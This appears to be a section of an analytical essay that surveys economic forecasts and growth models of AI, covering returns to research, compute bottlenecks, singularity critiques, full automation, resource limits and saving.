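Published forecasts give this view considerable support. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The lowest is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI will affect only 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Suh get 18 points by assuming that AI can do every task within twenty years. The 30-point estimate comes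 from an Epoch AI model that also leads to full automation, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

The fourteen figures are not strictly comparable. Some refer to TFP, some to output per worker and some to GDP, and the two largest are total growth rates rather than additions to normal growth. But adjusting for these differences would not close the gap between 3 and 18 percentage points.

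Karger and colleagues could test Cunningham's explanation more directly, because all their respondents had made forecasts for the same scenarios. They took the variance of the pooled forecasts, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, and split it by source:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

Y is growth, R is whether AI progress is rapid, I is the forecaster, and E is an average. From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side measure each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario, disagreement between forecasters within a scenario, and the difference the scenario makes. Karger and colleagues then divided the last term into uncertainty about which scenario will happen and disagreement about how likely each one is.

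They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 and 2.4 percent in the two cases. Weighted by these probabilities, their overall forecasts are 4.4 and about 2.8 percent, and they differ mainly because A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely. If Cunningham were right about the economists in the survey, their answers should have looked something like this.

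| Source of variance | Imaginary forecasters | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

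Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, which is large even when they are told how AI will progress. Their disagreements are overwhelmingly about how much the economy would grow in a given scenario. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely did not expect it to bring faster near-term growth than the others did. Their median forecast for 2025–2029 under rapid progress was 3.3 percent, against 3.5 percent among the rest.

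The result is weaker evidence against Cunningham than the table suggests. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of between 6.7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.1 points. Forecasts of growth under rapid progress differed far more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent for 2025–2029. Because most of these economists expect even very capable AI to have a modest effect on growth, disagreement about AI progress could hardly have affected their overall forecasts. It could still explain why Acemoglu and Epoch AI differ so much.

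The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one, although the economists differed most over the slow one. The middle half of them gave it a probability between 17 and 60 percent. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so respondents could imagine very different AI for the late 2040s. One economist wrote that the state of AI in 2030 has very little bearing on its state in 2050, while another saw a substantial chance of an AI take-off between those years in every scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the scenarios differently, but judge from the written reasons that this had a limited effect.

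For 2025–2029 there is less room for such differences, and economists still forecast growth of only 3.3 percent under rapid progress, which reflects their views about economics. In that scenario, machines outdo people at most tasks by 2030 but may not do so much earlier, so the forecast depends heavily on how quickly businesses could adopt them. The forecast for the late 2040s allows almost two decades for adoption and is only slightly higher. Cunningham's explanation therefore fits the published estimates well, but better AI alone would not persuade most of these economists to expect explosive growth. They would also have to change their minds about what limits growth once such machines exist.

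According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists agreed that AI could raise growth most by speeding up research and development. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 often gave this as their reason, and expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh the demographic and political obstacles that other respondents emphasised.

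## The case for growth that accelerates without limit

The best case for the strong statement rests on machines doing research. Human researchers are scarce, and new discoveries do little to raise their number. But a discovery that halved the computing power needed to run a software researcher would let the same computers run twice as many, and the extra researchers could make the next discovery sooner. Such a feedback loop can keep accelerating or die out, depending on how much harder each discovery is than the last.

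### The idea production function

Economists describe the results of research with an idea production function, whose usual form goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. The formula leaves out a constant that only sets the units. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the speed of new ones. This exponent appeared as 1 + φ in the earlier equation for infinite output, so the values of φ here are higher by one. When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement every year, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find.

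Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^(1−φ). With human researchers, R grows slowly, at a rate that depends on population and the share of people who do research. The growth rate of technology then settles at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of R.

In two imaginary economies, λ is 1 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. To sustain that rate, research effort has to grow by 1 percent a year in the "easy" economy, where φ is 0.5, and by 3 percent a year in the "hard" economy, where φ is −0.5.

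Now let AI take over the research. As Ord explains, the amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so with a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

and growth accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1. At exactly 1 growth is constant, and below 1 it slows down.

In the easy economy the sum is 1.5, the same exponent as in the earlier worked example, so growth climbs from 2 percent and technology becomes infinite after 100 years. In the hard economy the sum is 0.5, so growth slows from 2 to 1 percent over the same 100 years and technology only quadruples.

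Automation would probably also bring a jump in research effort, which changes the timing a great deal. If effort rises tenfold at the start, the easy economy reaches its singularity in 10 years. The hard economy starts out growing 20 percent a year, slows to 5 percent after 30 years, and falls back to 2 percent after 90, by which time its technology has improved a hundredfold. Even an economy that is always below the threshold could therefore grow extraordinarily fast for a generation.

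Researchers measure the returns to research with the ratio λ/(1−φ), which they call r. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and it is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is. The easy economy has an r of 2 and the hard economy an r of two-thirds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the intuition in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and 2 of those go back into the inputs, which therefore grow by 1 percent. When there are 400 units of input, growth of 1 percent takes 4 new units, so output must have doubled to keep the same pace. If output has more than doubled, growth speeds up. When growth is steady, r also equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

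### Feedback between sectors and through the economy

A single equation treats all technology as one thing. In practice, better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more software, and both help earn the money that pays for further research. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model these links in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, ideas get harder to find, but research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others.

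An invented example shows why links between technologies matter. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips speeds up further progress in that technology by 0.7 percent and progress in the other by 0.4 percent. If only one of them improved, its growth rate would fall over time. But when both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so growth accelerates.

This technological loop works alongside an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to AI companies. It uses a square matrix to show how much a 1 percent increase in each input, such as algorithms, data or computing power, speeds up the accumulation of every other input. It then tests whether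 the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies itself, exceeds 1. In the example of software and chips, this eigenvalue is 1.1.

Growth might accelerate without limit even without progress in algorithms, if more capable AI raises output and the output buys enough computing power to train still more capable AI. Something like this loop already happens inside AI companies, whose revenue has been roughly tripling each year. But investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, so the loop depends partly on investors' expectations.

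Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. It produced a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and other sectors were only 5 percent automated.

The six-year figure rests on strong assumptions. The model starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years do not include the wait for machines that can do it. It assumes that these machines match human researchers and that technology improves by making them cheaper to run. It also assumes that diminishing returns stay equally strong however far technology advances, so no technology ever comes close to a ceiling. The model is calibrated to trends from a period when people did most of the research and computing power was growing very fast, and those trends may not hold once either changes. The assumption that machines improve only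 by becoming cheaper is conservative. As Ord notes, machines could also make their successors more intelligent, and the most productive path would presumably combine lower running costs with greater intelligence.

Bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, though nothing guarantees that it will. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be made faster and the remaining tenth cannot, so the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. But if the part that cannot be made faster shrinks to a hundredth of the work and then to a thousandth, the cap rises to 100 and then 1,000 times the original speed.

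An acceleration in software might also fail to reach the rest of the economy, which would be one way to get a technological singularity without an economic one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Only the narrow abilities need to improve for the research loop to continue. They could get far ahead of the broad ones because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, while good data on less structured work are harder to get.

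### Measured returns to research

Research has become harder in most fields where anyone has measured it. Thorstad cites Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also cites studies of drug and agricultural research. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

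These figures are good evidence that φ is below 1, but growth can still accelerate if λ + φ is above 1, and the semiconductor figures favour that. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times. Since that pace held while research productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have risen about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of the technology, so r is about 5 in Thorstad's prime example of diminishing returns.

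Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also start from an r of about 5 for chips. They lower it to 3 because chip research requires more than thinking, then double it to 6 because better chips also let companies train more capable AI. They then reduce it to about 4 because the easy discoveries have already been made. These adjustments are rough, and many experts believe chipmakers are nearing physical limits, which could make past returns a poor guide.

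The estimates for software are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several published ones, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite two others.

| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, adjusted to fit AI research as a whole | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
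| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | none given |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | none given |
| AI efficiency at a fixed level of performance (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Every central estimate except the one for chess is at least 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for chip technology alone and about 75 percent for the two together. These figures exclude regulation and other human obstacles.

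Tadepalli's estimate divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the factor of two that the loop needs. A small change in method could reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as well as staff, and put the growth of research effort at threefold a year. Dividing Tadepalli's growth rate for efficiency by this higher rate gives an r of 0.84.

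In Tadepalli's model, cheaper AI is not enough, because people remain the bottleneck unless machines also keep taking over new kinds of research task. The simple equation leaves out this condition. It treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

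To measure how fast that happens, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people, and that a little under half of the increase in length comes from better software rather than more computing power. Any return above 1 would be enough, and the resulting estimate is 3.45, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

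Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49 percent chance of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. No explosion occurred in the slowest fifth of cases, while 85 percent of cases in the fastest fifth had one. Published estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten.

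Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can sustain itself now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They set the returns to research at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They put the effect of better algorithms on capability at 6.5. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

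Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after the models' scores had risen by about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so even 9 percent may be too high. At 9 percent, the loop has a little under 60 percent of the strength it needs.

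The effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding systems had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate is better evidence about the present than about the limit of what automated research could do.

### Computing power for experiments

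AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the threshold depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, when the amount of computing power is fixed:

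| Elasticity | Condition for acceleration | Result in the easy economy (φ = 0.5, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Growth accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Growth is constant if γ is one half |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Growth slows down |

Here γ is the weight of computing power in research. The condition for an elasticity below 1 is very hard to meet, because if φ were above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu call that fairly implausible.

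They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The first estimate was 2.58, so the original threshold still applies.

However, the largest models also grew enormously, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

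Twenty-seven observations are too few to settle which version is right. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training did, at every company and in every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

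Some evidence suggests that discoveries also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If improvements help mainly on ever larger computers, automated researchers with a fixed stock of machines would soon find little that helped. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that there may be methods that work well without more computing power, which companies had little reason to look for because they expected to have more each year.

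Automated researchers might also get more out of each experiment by designing it carefully or by learning from small trials. A growing economy can buy more computers, so the limit on experiments is a bigger problem for an explosion in software alone than for the economic loop. But the loop can then move no faster than people or machines can build chip factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition alone stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

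### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that defenders of the singularity offer far too little evidence for their extraordinary assumptions about growth. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Much of Thorstad's argument applies to technology in general as well as to machine intelligence.

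David Chalmers proposes a more general principle, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement.

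That criticism of Chalmers is fair, but it applies less to the economic models. They include diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges some earlier work does, and they rely on estimates of r instead of an anecdote. Thorstad also writes that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. Because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, such confidence seems unjustified about the early stages of an acceleration, though it is easier to defend for a rise in intelligence of many orders of magnitude.

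Every estimate of r describes a limited stretch of past progress, so the difficulty about many rounds of improvement remains. Ord, who takes explosive growth seriously, reaches much the same conclusion as Thorstad. Unless researchers know the exact form of the relationship between technology and further progress, they cannot confirm or rule out a singularity by measuring over a finite range, because the outcome also depends on returns at all the higher levels of technology. The measurements are also noisy, and close to the threshold a small error changes the forecast from runaway growth to a slowdown.

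Thorstad also objects that growth in computing power does not bring proportional growth in intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept.

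Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the argument from games. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so each equal gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. The same progress is therefore linear in points and exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, though economic output does not have this ambiguity.

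### Infinite output and the limits of the models

Finite matter and energy rule out infinite output, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the central quantity in these models will become infinite. Physicists often take a singularity as a sign that a model must fail before that point. Exponential models of animal populations also fail eventually, but they describe the early years well. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat accelerating growth as only one part of an S-shaped curve.

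Some quantities could become infinite without breaking any physical law. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which is infinite if the machine never makes one. So an infinite score on a measure of AI performance would not imply infinite intelligence, let alone infinite output.

Several limits could end the acceleration. Chips and algorithms may approach the best performance that their designs allow, or AI may run short of data about tasks that are hard to describe or check. In the very long run, the energy of a single star would limit growth, and expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. The volume within reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth at any rate.

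The time each improvement takes may impose a tighter limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes them two years. Because they then think twice as fast, each later doubling takes half as long as the last, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The argument fails if some step can't keep getting shorter. Ord notes that software that helps a model use its tools can change in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

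Ord himself suggests that growth would accelerate while machines shortened these steps, then continue exponentially at a very fast but constant rate, and finally level off.

This reading keeps the models defensible, but if the growth rate eventually stops rising, the strong statement is false as it stands. The important question is then how high growth gets before a limit takes effect. On the easy economy's path, with output rising in proportion to technology, technology must improve a hundredfold for growth to reach 20 percent a year. Computer chips have improved by far more than that, but a repeat of the whole rise in American GDP per person since 1870 would bring growth to only about 8 percent a year.

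## The case for very fast but finite growth once machines can do all work

Machines that could do every job would speed up growth even without any new discoveries. A country can already use its savings to build more factories, but it cannot add workers in the same way. If machines could staff the factories, saving would expand the whole economy in proportion. Trammell and Korinek conclude that, under almost any standard assumptions, automating production would greatly raise growth even if research were not automated.

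### Machines that build machines

Their simplest case treats machines and people as perfect substitutes:

Y = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. A and B are the yearly output of one machine and one worker, so A here describes only machines, not the whole economy. Because output is measured in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

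Suppose people invest 20 percent of output in machines, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Once machines do all the work, output grows at a yearly rate of s × A − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Growth is 5 percent a year if A is 0.5, 20 percent if A is 1.25 and 30 percent if A is 1.75. The rate stays constant because each new machine adds as much output as the one before.

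The labour share is B × L / (A × K + B × L). It falls towards zero because the machines' output keeps growing while the workers' output stays the same. With A at 1.75, the workers' share falls from 90 percent to 10 percent within seven or eight years, while their wages stay the same.

If A rises too, growth accelerates, which is the milder form of the strong statement. The number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second. Companies would have good reason to raise A, because once labour no longer limits output, better machines become the most profitable thing to invent.

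The case fails if A is low, because the machines must be cheap relative to their output as well as capable. The American capital stock is worth about three years of GDP, so each dollar of capital goes with about 33 cents of output a year in an economy where people still do most of the work. Machines that could do everything but produced only a third of their own cost each year would give growth of 1.7 percent.

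Rapid growth might need less than full automation. Suppose machines can build machines without workers, but consumer goods still require both labour and machines, with a Cobb–Douglas production function and an exponent of one third on machines. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and the labour share in consumer goods stays constant. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines to be exactly one. If the elasticity is lower, labour limits consumption however many machines there are.

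### What a machine worker may cost

Erdil and Besiroglu turn the condition on cost into dollars. In their model, technology stands still and society divides its saving between ordinary capital and digital workers, each as productive as an average American worker. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if a digital worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost, also about $15,000, uses 2023 hardware prices and assumes that suitable software would need as much computation as the human brain, about 10^15 operations a second.

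The match between the two figures is partly luck. Estimates of the brain's computation vary widely, and an estimate of 10^16 operations a second would raise the cost to $150,000 and lower growth in the model to about 6 percent, before subtracting anything for wear. Physical work also needs robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which cuts them tenfold in a little over eight years, and software might eventually use computing power more efficiently than brains do. The 30 percent figure should get little weight as a forecast, but the calculation bases the argument on prices that anyone can check.

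The digital workforce would start small. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That stock of computing power has been doubling every ten months. At the same pace, the number of virtual researchers would match the American labour force of 165 million in under three and a half years.

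Erdil and Besiroglu argue that in most countries, bringing everyone up to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply GDP by orders of magnitude without any new technology. They are answering the objection, in which they see some truth, that more workers doing the same jobs would only produce more of the same goods, which people would soon have enough of.

Even very expensive machines would eventually be worth building, because wages rise and the price of a machine need not. Suppose a robot that could do any job cost $500,000 a year in interest and upkeep, and the average worker earned $60,000. If wages grew by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stayed the same, the robot would become cheaper than the worker after about 107 years. From then on, growth would follow the pattern of the machine economy. Trammell and Korinek infer that this regime will probably arrive at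 some point, regardless of current economic data. The argument assumes that wages keep rising until then, and it cannot be used to predict the date.

### A ceiling set by land

Economies also need inputs that nobody can manufacture. In the model mentioned earlier, Trammell and Korinek let land stand for natural resources in general:

Y = A × M^α × W^(1−α)

W is the fixed amount of land. M combines capital and labour, both of which machines can now supply, and α is their combined share of income. A is again total factor productivity (TFP).

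Diminishing returns come back, because ever more machines share the same land. Without better technology, growth would stop. With better technology, it gets a large multiplier. A 1 percent rise in TFP raises output by 1 percent. The extra output pays for 1 percent more machines, which raise output by a further α percent, which pays for still more machines. The total effect is 1 + α + α² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−α). In the long run, output therefore grows at

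g_A / (1 − α)

where g_A is the growth rate of TFP. The table shows the result when TFP grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of income earned by machines | Share earned by inputs in fixed supply | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (today's capital share) | 67%, mostly labour | 1.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% |

Because land is finite, growth settles at a constant rate instead of rising forever, so there is no singularity. If land earns 5 percent of income, that rate is still thirteen times what the same technical progress delivers today. Finite resources therefore rule out the strong statement but not explosive growth. The rate is sensitive to land's share of income, and would be half as high if that share were 10 percent.

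Growth may also take a very long time to settle. If people again save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and capital is worth three years' output when machines take over, growth starts at about 2.6 percent. It then takes more than a century to reach 10 percent, because a 1 percent yearly gain in TFP makes machines more productive only slowly. If machines instead produce their own value in a little under ten months, growth is 20 percent from the start, so the price of machines matters as much here as it did without land.

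Very fast growth could come sooner if machines improve as fast as computers have. Davidson describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers take over all labour while their productivity doubles every two years. In the model, economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year.

Wages do worse when the model includes land. Without land, wages stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes for people and only machines improve, but rise rapidly if people remain even slightly different from machines. With land, wages fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes, because machines and people compete for the same resources. Hourly pay could therefore fall while the economy grew by 20 percent a year.

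### Information and data in place of labour

In Nordhaus's supply-side singularity, runaway growth doesn't require perfect substitution. Capital, increasingly in the form of computers and software, only has to be a gross substitute for labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above one. The next table shows why one is the dividing line, using an economy with a capital share of one third where capital is multiplied and labour stays fixed.

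| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the capital | Output with 10,000 times the capital | Capital share by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 times | 1.5 times | almost 0 |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 22 times | 33% |
| 2 | 16 times | 1,156 times | 98% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of capital can raise output by more than half. With an elasticity of 2, capital ends up producing nearly everything, and the economy behaves like the one in which machines build machines. Davidson assumes that the productivity of capital improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model, so growth rises without limit but output never becomes infinite. If technology stopped improving, growth would stay at whatever rate it had reached. The model has no land, and adding a fixed input of the kind described above brings back the ceiling.

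Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), economists at MIT, have since dropped even the requirement of gross substitution in *Data-Driven Automation*. AI needs data about a task to do it, and producing goods generates such data as a by-product. The data make machines better at tasks they already do and let them take over new ones, and data, unlike machines, do not wear out. In their model, if society also saves and builds more capital, growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are strong complements, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. Capital and labour need not be gross substitutes at any particular moment, because automation eventually makes them so.

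This result belongs with the strong statement, and it depends heavily on capital. With a fixed capital stock, Farboodi and colleagues find that automation may start fast but always ends up slow, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time. For example, if that share were one divided by the number of years, it would be a tenth in year 10 but would not reach a hundredth until year 100. The model also assumes that enough data would let machines do any task.

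### Two earlier estimates of the odds

Davidson concluded in 2021 that the probability of explosive growth this century was more than 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then leads to growth above 30 percent a year. Elsewhere in the same work, he puts the overall chance at about 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu present this higher estimate as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson states it without that condition.

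Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is also imprecise. Their introduction gives even odds that widespread automation will happen and explosive growth will follow, while their discussion gives the same odds for explosive growth *if* nearly everything is automated. Both can be exactly right only if the automation is certain. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of their paper, puts the odds at "about even" in one place and perhaps slightly better than even in another. Erdil and Besiroglu are firmer about the lower end, calling any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low once AI can do most or all tasks.

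Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu have since worked mostly on how soon such AI might arrive and whether automated research would be self-reinforcing. In 2025 Davidson estimated a chance of about 50 percent that research on software alone would accelerate, which is a separate question from the one about output by 2100. Erdil, Besiroglu and others built a model in 2025. Trammell and Korinek, who call parts of it speculative, report that it projects almost full automation of research within several years and rapid growth after that. Erdil's own ten-year forecast for the United States is lower.

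AI has advanced a great deal since 2021 and 2023, so the chance of suitable machines arriving this century looks higher now than Davidson's minimum of 30 percent. Progress in AI has much less bearing on the chance that such machines would lead to explosive growth, because that depends on obstacles that the growth models leave out.

### Energy, land and the speed of construction

Land and other natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not rising appreciably. Trammell and Korinek add that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for a thousandfold increase in energy use. They also estimate that buildings and cities cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built-up area could grow about 67-fold.

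Explosive growth would use up these margins quickly. At 30 percent a year, and with no gains in efficiency, the economy would run out of habitable land after 16 years and reach the thousandfold limit on energy after 26. At 20 percent a year, it would take 23 and 38 years. The land figures also assume that no land is kept for farms or forests. Better technology would extend both limits, but without it explosive growth would last for decades at most. That is enough for Erdil and Besiroglu, who ask only whether growth could pass 30 percent before resources stop it.

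The share of income that goes to resources is low today but may not stay low. Many studies find that energy and other inputs are poor substitutes over a few years and better ones over longer periods. Trammell and Korinek take this to mean that the resource share may have stayed low only because technology kept making resources go further. If machines multiplied faster than that technology improved, resources would become scarce and their share would rise. At a resource share of 20 percent, the 20 percent growth in the earlier table would fall to 5 percent. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before any such slowdown.

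Construction may be the tighter limit, because growth depends on how fast people and machines can add power stations, mines and chip factories. No large economy has come close to growing 30 percent a year. China grew about 10 percent a year for decades, and about 15 percent in its best years, by adopting existing technology. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that explosive growth needs only twice China's best rate, and that machines would help. Davidson notes that some businesses already grow by 30 percent a year. But a single business can hire staff and buy equipment from the rest of the economy, which the world economy as a whole cannot do.

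Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the risk of a bottleneck. Growth sped up about 30-fold after farming began before slow population growth became a new bottleneck. On that record alone, they put the chance of another bottleneck before a further tenfold acceleration at 40 percent. They lower that estimate because they cannot identify a convincing candidate, and they think scarce inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The 40 percent is based on a single historical case, so neither it nor the revision is strong evidence.

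### Who would save

Growth in all these models depends on people continuing to invest, but automation takes income from workers, who now do part of the saving. Edhan and Hellman (2026) show in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that rapid automation could undermine itself by reducing the saving that funds it. Automation becomes self-sustaining at a point they call breakaway, when saving out of the income from machines covers the cost of maintaining and extending automation.

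In an economy with an output of 100, workers might earn 65 and save 10 percent of it, while owners earn 35 and save 30 percent. Workers then save 6.5 a year and owners save 10.5. If continued automation costs 15, owners' savings fall 4.5 short, and workers' savings must cover the rest. Once owners earn half of the 100, they save 15 and can cover the cost alone. In this example, automation helps finance itself by moving income to people who save more. Edhan and Hellman find that such a shift can bring breakaway closer even when the next step of automation lowers output.

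The result reverses if the owners are mainly retired people living off their wealth. Suppose they save 5 percent of their income and workers save 20 percent. Total saving is then nearly 15 percent of all income, but it falls to 8 percent if the owners' share of income rises to 80 percent. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than those who live off wages. This supports the first example, though several economists have modelled the second.

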